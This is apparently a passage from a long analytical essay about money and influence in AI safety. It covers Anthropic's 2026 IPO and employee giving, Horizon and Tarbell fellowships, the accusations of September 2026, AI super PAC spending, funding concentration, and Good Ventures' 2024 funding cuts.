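People who favour taking the jobs argue that somebody will build advanced AI in any case, so the builders should include people who are afraid of it. MacAskill's question about jobs in trading, who would otherwise have taken them, also applies here. If a worried researcher turns down a place on Anthropic's safety team, it may go to somebody less careful. Staff can also study the newest models before outsiders can, and can object internally to a release.

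Opponents reply that a company's safety work also helps it sell its products. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists research on safety and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, among activities that have both public benefit and "for-profit value", and the company says it keeps them in-house for that reason. A researcher who makes Claude more reliable may therefore be both reducing a risk and helping Anthropic raise money for the next, more powerful model. Counting the people "working on safety" cannot show which effect is larger.

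Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risk and related causes. The offices were popular, but Lightcone closed them in March 2023. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, explained that he was no longer confident that helping this community grow did more good than harm. He gave FTX as one example of harm. He also thought that research on training models from human feedback, some of it by people worried about AI, had made chatbots easier to sell and so attracted investment to the industry.

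The case is useful because Lightcone had a motive to believe the opposite, having spent a year and a half building up the offices. But it is an imperfect test of the argument about companies, because Lightcone was also running out of money after FTX collapsed, and its staff wanted to reconsider their relationship with effective altruism as a whole. They might have closed the offices even if they had thought well of the AI companies.

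Some of the sharpest criticism now comes from former employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. An open letter that week described the company as a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Coxon's career can support either side. He was free to leave and say what he thought, and people listened partly because he had worked there. But he left because he thought the danger was severe, which suggests that working there had not given him enough power to reduce it.

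The two sides differ mainly on how easily a company could replace someone who turned down a job, and on how much employees influence its plans. An engineer who makes training runs faster probably has a close substitute, so refusing the job would barely delay the company and accepting it would do little harm. Good safety researchers are scarcer, so it matters more whether they accept. Influence is harder to assess than replacement, because companies rarely publish the plans that their staff talked them out of.

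Tallinn tried to influence AI companies from the inside as an investor. He complained to Semafor of "a dissonance" between companies' private concern and their public reluctance to act on it. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. If Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, could not persuade it to sign, a junior researcher probably won't change its strategy alone. She may have more influence over decisions closer to her own work.

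### Employees as the next donors

A trainee who joins an AI company usually receives shares in it, so she then has the same conflict of interest as the donor who paid for her fellowship. In May 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares back to the company, with a limit of $2 million each. Someone who had joined the safety team in early 2023 could have become a millionaire, and a potential donor to the programme that trained her, while Anthropic was still private.

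Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) before falling back. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). OpenAI is also preparing a public offering but had not held one by then.

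The New Indian Express reports in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its scheme for matching gifts of shares. The company says that these gifts, the founders' pledge and a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. If stockholders approve, the fund will receive 5% of the shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price. Its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

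Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so the fund is not an independent charity. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts, and its main example of how they might be used is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the fund will pay for training safety researchers. If it did, Anthropic would be funding the courses that prepare its own applicants, a much more direct conflict of interest than any involving Moskovitz.

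Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted forecast of this giving. In May 2026 she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, but pointed out that it is less than a tenth of American giving.

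Both the valuations and the payout rate in that calculation could turn out to be wrong. The Next Web notes that in Ransohoff's model, annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster, and an estimate that sensitive could fall just as far. The forecast's 10% payout rate also looks optimistic for the largest single donor, the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That minimum is less than 1% of its roughly $130 billion in assets.

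The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI's business, not cash, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Don Howard, who heads a California foundation, called an early round of $40.5 million in grants "an embarrassingly small amount", and other philanthropic leaders doubt the foundation's independence. Its position shows the limits of the remedy that Moskovitz and Tuna chose. Nobody can pocket the gains on these shares because a non-profit owns them, but the foundation can spend far more if OpenAI prospers, so it has an obvious reason to avoid funding anyone who might seriously hold the company back.

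Individual employees' giving could be more varied. Some will give to malaria charities or animal welfare, and some may pay for work that embarrasses their employer. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects many of the newly rich to be effective altruists, whether or not they call themselves that, and thinks that is bad. If he is right about their beliefs, the money will tend to go to causes and organisations that existing grantmakers know well. Employees and founders will also have money to spend on politics.

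Much of the new wealth may pass through Coefficient Giving. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. When Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient Giving as Anthropic's foundation, Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said that it lacked the "personal stakes" that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it funds many of the same subjects as the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of his colleagues.

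The denial is accurate about the past. Coefficient Giving has distributed about $7 billion, nearly all of it from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and it plans to send about half of its 2026 giving to global health charities through GiveWell. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic shares didn't fund Redwood's grant either.

According to KSL, Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving "might grow a lot", though he did not expect it to become overwhelmingly dominant. If the new money comes from Anthropic's staff, grantmakers there will have to keep those donors happy while judging proposals from people who think Anthropic should not exist. They may manage this, since many universities take money from people their professors criticise. One sign of success would be that groups like the one that protested outside Anthropic's offices can get grants on the same terms as a fellowship whose graduates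 might work there.

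## Paying for posts in government, journalism and campaigns

A donor who wants AI policy to change can pay the salary of someone who works for a senator or a newspaper editor. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker has given large grants to two organisations that fund such posts: the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places them in newsrooms as reporters. The host directs each fellow's work, so the donor can't tell a fellow what to put in a bill or an article. But many of these posts would probably not exist without the donor's money.

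### How a Horizon fellow gets into a Senate office

Someone who wants to work on AI policy in Congress applies first to Horizon. If Horizon accepts her, it trains her and helps her find a host, which can be a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. The hosts decide whom to offer a place. Most fellows choose among several offers, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a listings site that reproduced the terms for the 2026 cohort. Horizon then pays her $113,000 a year, or $75,000 if she is a junior fellow, plus $15,000 for health care. Her host supervises and directs all of her work.

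A senator gets a specialist for up to two years without paying her. A full fellow costs Horizon about $256,000 over that time, before training and overheads.

Horizon recruits well outside effective altruism. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised the 2027 fellowship to ordinary students and recent graduates, and mentioned a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon's career accelerator is for people who need money and contacts while they move into AI policy. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) gives the example of a mid-career professional who has to get through 3 to 12 months between jobs. Opportunity Desk reported that in July 2026 Horizon was seeking specialists to start AI security work in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

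### What Politico found in 2023

Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows had posts at two congressional committees, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks such as RAND.

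Politico inferred that this network was pushing Washington to focus on the risk of human extinction, possibly at the expense of harms that AI already causes, and that this could benefit the leading AI companies. It had evidence that the fellows took part in policymaking. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that they would be involved in "drafting legislation", and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

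It had much less evidence that any fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time, so in this case donor money brought someone into a lasting government job.

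The article's best evidence of an attempt to shape a law concerns RAND rather than Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not yet final. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

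Think tanks also received far more money than the fellowship did. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, more than 30 times the nearly $3 million it had set aside for the first Horizon cohort.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, also sat on Anthropic's board, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

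Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench those few companies, because only they could cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the firms that build them, not smaller ones. Who is right depends on where a law sets its threshold and how quickly small companies grow past it.

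### Horizon's reply, and the older fellowships

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI or direct them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants.

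In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. In 2023, Horizon's web page no longer included the passage about global catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot may well have described the 2023 selection accurately, but the people who designed the first cohort had the funder's interests in mind.

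The arrangement was legal. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not be allowed to work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Neither accused Horizon of breaking a rule. Horizon already provided part of the disclosure Skaggs wanted by publishing its fellows' biographies on its website. But when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot didn't answer.

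Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to other groups that pay for technical fellows in Congress, among them TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks private money should never pay for congressional staff, since Congress accepts it from respectable bodies. They don't answer Stretton, whose objection is about what a fellow works on. His standard would also bar a scientific society from paying for a chemist who advises on research budgets. Horizon differed from these groups because its first cohort depended on money from one couple, who also owned part of a company that bills the fellows worked on might regulate. A fellowship with many unrelated sponsors would be harder to accuse of a conflict of interest.

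Zwetsloot also argued that government offices should have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them, and he hoped that schemes like his would one day be unnecessary. Few people on either side dispute the shortage of experts. But the shortage makes a fellow more influential, because if nobody else in the office understands how a language model works, the senator has no second opinion to compare with hers.

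The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper objected that fellows had at times worked on policy affecting effective altruists' goals, and noted that many in the movement want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Almost any job in AI policy would involve such work. Evidence that a fellow had pushed an office toward something its senator did not want would be more telling.

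### Reporters on Tarbell's payroll

Tarbell's scheme for journalists works much the same way. Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and then with newsrooms. Successful applicants take a three-month remote course about AI and journalism and spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom, with a possible extra year. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, rising to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review.

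Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants built from public sources, lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million and Tallinn gave $2.1 million, so about 97% of the recorded money came from the philanthropy of early investors in Anthropic, which Tarbell's fellows may have to report on.

Tarbell says that it selects fellows for journalistic ability and knowledge of AI, and that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tested this against the 2025 cohort's work and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But the stories it lists as worrying include ones about deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, biased models, and the electricity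 that data centres use. These are mostly the present-day harms that critics accuse effective altruists of neglecting. The review also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who write a good deal about safety and regulation without Tarbell's support.

One story shows how a conflict can arise. Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to Tarbell. NBC told its readers about the connection. Each outlet decides whether to print such a notice, and an outlet can hardly be expected to print one every time a fellow writes about Anthropic, although the financial tie there is much larger.

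The Examiner also pointed out that NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. Newsrooms are short of money, so a free reporter on AI may be the only new reporter an editor gets that year. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. A fellowship can also lead to a permanent job. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* announced that the newsletter had begun to pay Kai Williams itself, after Tarbell had supported his work for a period.

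Tarbell has since started to pay for whole projects. It plans to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for a video podcast at National Public Radio, which will also get a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

Other journalism funders have views on AI too. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, gives each of its nine AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) complains that large technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and capturing the media through grants. A young reporter who thinks extinction is a distraction can therefore find funding too, though she would get at most a third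 of Tarbell's lowest salary.

### The accusations of September 2026

The dispute over funded posts became part of a national political fight in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that had more than 100 million views within a day or two. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He named METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

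Trump administration officials responded by attacking what effective altruists believe, rather than who pays them. Forlini reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology dangerous.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column that agreed with him. Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, made a similar charge against organisations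 that warn about AI.

The Stanford Review, Thiel's old student newspaper, went furthest, alleging a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said the network had exploited the Hugging Face breach, an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in turn. To show that the people involved belonged to one network, it listed their grants, past jobs, forum accounts, marriages and former girlfriends.

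A grant, which means that one organisation's work partly depended on another's money, is very different evidence from an old forum account, which means that someone once joined a discussion. The table sorts the main claims, including some from amuse, in *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, and from The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

| Claimed tie | Who claims it | What supports it | Kind of tie |
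|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's and Tallinn's philanthropy pays for Tarbell | Washington Examiner | About $25.2 million in Manifund's database | Payment |
| Coefficient Giving pays for Redwood Research, which investigated the breach | The Stanford Review | A $36 million grant in November 2025 | Payment |
| Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, whose staff spread Coxon's thread | amuse | $516,000 and more than $2 million, which the newsletter says are on the fund's 2025 list | Payment, reported second-hand |
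| The same fund pays for the group of Peter Wildeford, who also spread the thread | amuse | The $1.635 million it cites went to the AI Policy Institute, but it places Wildeford at the AI Policy Network | Unclear |
| Good Ventures gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022 | Townhall | No amount or grant record | Payment, unconfirmed |
| FTX money connects Page Hedley, who helped with the employees' letter, to the network | The Stanford Review | FTX's fund closed in 2022, and he joined the charity it had supported in 2024 | Former employer |
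| METR is tied to Anthropic | The Blaze | METR began inside a centre led by Amodei's former housemate | Acquaintance |

The payments at the top of the table are large, and they support one important part of the accusation, that the same few donors have put money into both Anthropic and organisations that warn the public about companies like it. The claim about METR is weaker. The Blaze's list consists of friendships, former jobs and Oxford degrees, and METR denies that it lacks independence, as Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) acknowledges. Someone who used to live with a researcher's boss might still go easy on him. That would be a reason to add evaluators from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for a verdict.

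Some details are wrong. Townhall says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it. The New York Post used figures from a group called the Bull Moose Project to say that "doomers" had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called this deceptive. The $5.9 billion is about what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to all causes, including malaria nets, and the $37.8 billion is identical to the March estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders had promised to all causes.

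None of the payments proves coordination. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so somebody must have briefed the paper in advance. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. But people who resign in protest often want publicity, and the first accounts to repost him belonged to professional campaigners, who watch for such news. Even amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Fortune (2026) suggests that the thread spread widely because Coxon quit after voters had turned against data centres, unlike earlier researchers who quit with warnings.

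Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the companies' behaviour refutes the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that if they wanted the public to hear about extinction, they would not discourage employees from discussing it, and worried staff would not have to resign to talk. This is only partly persuasive, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning within an hour and a half and kept his job.

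The Stanford Review's reasoning would also implicate its own side. Sacks once edited the Review, and according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*, he now backs a super PAC that plans to spend at least $100 million on candidates who support Trump's AI policy. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) Anyone who accepts shared history as proof of a plot would have to conclude that Thiel's circle arranged the article, though there is no evidence that it did.

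### Campaign money on both sides

After the November midterm elections, Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, compared spending by super PACs focused on AI in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). She used Federal Election Commission filings that Transformer had compiled up to 6 November. The super PACs had spent $72.3 million: $27.9 million by groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules. Coefficient Giving, which funds Transformer, takes a side in this dispute, but the filings are public and anyone can check the sums. The final reports are due on 3 December.

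So the side less known for its money spent more. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main industry network, said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

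| Group | Aim | Main sources of money | People who run it or speak for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national law, light regulation | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier AI companies | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm); Amodei ($1 million) and Anthropic researchers | Brad Carson |
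| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Technology workers, teachers' unions ($11.7 million raised) | Shaunna Thomas |
| Tomorrow Together | The same | Democratic donors | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy |

Individual donors from these communities also gave. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism circle, told Curi that he started giving because he feared Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, funded a group called Dream NYC.

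Anthropic's gifts are harder to trace than Brockman's because a non-profit attached to a super PAC, unlike the super PAC itself, does not have to name its donors. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not go toward elections. But the Stanford Review says that Public First's non-profit supplied most of the money for one of the network's super PACs, and that Anthropic is the non-profit's main funder. Both can be true if the non-profit has other donors, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) mentions millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. Still, a gift for salaries and research frees other money for advertisements.

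The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits. It includes Anthropic and OpenAI in the same total, rather than treating Anthropic as the opposition, because both have a financial interest in how the government regulates them.

It's not clear what effect this spending had. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so a national swing toward them could explain these results about as well as the spending could.

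Little of the campaign money seems to have gone to recruiting people from the rationalist community. The leaders in the table whose backgrounds are known came from party politics, and Vlasto had also been the spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Wilcox notes that Anthropic likewise hired former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, for its policy team. They had contacts in Washington that they could not have made through a student club. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. At $128,000 a year each, that would have paid for Horizon fellows for a combined total of about 166 years. A donor who wants to change who works on AI policy gets far more for the money by funding the fellowship, and attracts less attention.

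### Leicht's argument about the coming money

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that the newly rich employees of AI companies could do harm by giving to the right cause through too few organisations. He writes in *The Flood* that few safety groups in Washington have experienced political staff. New donors look for an established group, so the largest ones get most of the money. They use it to build connections and a track record, which attract more donors. Whatever tactics those groups have chosen then become those of the whole movement.

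His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have preempted, or overridden, many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention the bill's safety provisions.

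Leicht, who admits that he liked the bill, says the groups expected a better deal later and had joined a broad alliance with labour unions, child-safety campaigners and populists, many of whom would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. He calls both choices reasonable. But he objects that nobody with money was backing the opposite approach, so a politician who wanted to try such a trade would learn that it leads to hostile advertisements.

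The episode also counts against the Stanford Review's account of a single network. According to the Review, Anthropic is the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee. But a group allied with the super PACs that Anthropic's money helped to build attacked the bill he had drafted, which is hard to explain if the donors were directing both him and the group.

Gage's survey partly supports Leicht. The safety side is not uniform, because Public First backed candidates from both parties while the populist groups mostly targeted Republicans. But the faction she calls Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills, had no super PAC money. They are the most likely to consider the sort of bargain Leicht wanted debated.

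The established groups can reply that a movement with several voices is easier to divide, and that waiting has worked. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which should strengthen the groups' position in the next negotiation. Leicht could be right about the narrow field but wrong about that bill.

More money alone won't resolve Leicht's worry, because he thinks some positions common among donors in San Francisco have no operatives in Washington to argue for them. Donors would have to pay for new organisations with their own staff and their own view of preemption. The next bill that offers safety rules in exchange for preemption will be a fair test. If well-funded safety groups argue on both sides of it, and people who worked for the losing side can still get jobs in the field afterwards, Leicht's worry will be much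 less convincing.

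## Dependence on a few funders and what follows when one withdraws

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. This dependence on a small number of sources, called funding concentration, can shape recruitment even if the largest funder never tells anyone whom to hire. Someone who loses an argument about AI policy can stay in the field only if somebody will pay for her next job.

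Applicants look at past grants and propose something similar. Organisations advertise jobs in work they expect to win grants for, and students train for those jobs. A researcher who thinks the funder's strategy is wrong may keep quiet, because she would struggle to replace the grant. All of this can happen even when the funder means well. Academics who depend on a single government research council are in much the same position.

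A dominant funder's mistakes also affect more people. Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was now catching up. It was glad that a smaller independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had already been making grants for such research. Researchers with projects ready during the delay had fewer places to apply.

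### How concentrated the money is

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem, has made the best-known attempt to count the money. David Sacks cited her work in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. By then, she had traced more than $1 billion to donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025). In her October 2026 map, she puts the total at $2.879 billion and attributes about 71% of it (roughly $2.04 billion) to Coefficient Giving.

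Totals like these mix different kinds of spending. By Fortune's account, Weiss-Blatt's research covers think tanks, non-profits and futurists, and the $1 billion went to efforts to study existential risk as well as to reduce it. A count that broad can include both a doctoral student's stipend and a campaign for a moratorium. It also covers many years and includes grants from Bankman-Fried that some recipients later had to return. A grantee can't learn from a funder's share of an all-time total who could replace her grant today.

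The figure for Coefficient Giving is nevertheless plausible. By its own count, it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI by mid-2023. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose numbers are often best guesses from public information, lists $400 million for 2025 and a projected $1 billion for 2026. If three-quarters of the 2026 money had gone out by October, Coefficient Giving would have had to spend about $400 million between mid-2023 and the end of 2024 to reach Weiss-Blatt's figure, which is believable for a programme that was growing quickly.

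Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is close to 0 when many funders each give a little, and 1 when a single funder gives everything. A 71% share contributes 0.71², or about 0.50, before anyone else is counted. If one other donor gave the remaining 29%, the index would be 0.59. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, here between 1.7 and 2. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18. Charity isn't a market with prices, so the comparison is only rough.

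The bulletin's figures allow a second calculation for single years. The 2026 columns are forecasts.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Share | Share squared | 2026, expected | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | 0.521 | $1 billion | 56% | 0.311 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | 0.012 | $350 million | 20% | 0.038 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | 0.004 | $30 million | 2% | under 0.001 |
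| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | 0.003 | $100 million | 6% | 0.003 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | 0 | $250 million | 14% | 0.019 |
| All others | $29 million | 5% | 0.001 | $63 million | 4% | under 0.001 |
| Total | $554 million | | 0.54 | $1,793 million | | 0.37 |

Funding in the field may be becoming less concentrated, even though Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its grants. But much of the change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, the 2026 concentration index would be 0.48. A critic of OpenAI who has fallen out with Coefficient Giving would gain little from this new funder.

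The index probably understates dependence, because the bulletin lists grantmakers but not the donors behind them. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, which now makes grants itself. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, a site where donors and regrantors fund projects in public. The bulletin also leaves out any AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving has not published.

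### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and that, by default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grants, and less than 10% of any one area. It apologised to the grantees, whom it had already told, and said that their work was still valuable. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It explained that working on so many strategies had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on the ones where they "feel more bought in".

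The announcement did not list the sub-causes, but people who followed the cuts named wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave research on whether digital minds could have moral standing as an example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics online. He said that each grant took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, that it caused him stress, and that he felt responsible for what his grantees did. He had tried to make narrower cuts, but he could not predict which grants he would regret. He objected particularly to the rationalist habit of judging an idea separately from the person who holds it, which he thought gave people with fringe opinions a way in. He did not want to discover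 that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He would rather give up some grants that he thought would probably do good than go on like that.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure lost its support, thought "sub-causes" was a misleading description. He said Good Ventures had drawn up something closer to a blacklist, which excluded groups for their associations or the conclusions they might reach, even if they worked on AI safety. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

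The two men disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Moskovitz agreed that he had made broad cuts and that he no longer wanted responsibility for the rationalist community. He denied that this was all about public relations, and some of his reasons, such as his limited time, have little to do with it. But an organiser who read only the official statement would have thought that a grant depended on her subject, and could not have known that the people she associated with might matter too.

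Habryka also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer fund much of what they considered most cost-effective. Berger agreed that the loss was not trivial but would not call it huge. He said his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up Good Ventures' time. So the decision also affected some applicants in areas Good Ventures had not left.

### What the grantees lost, and what replaced it

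Lightcone had lost part of its support before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists two grants from 2023 totalling $2.96 million over two years. One was $2.59 million, or about $1.3 million a year, for LessWrong and exploratory projects. The other was a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend around $3 million over the next twelve months.

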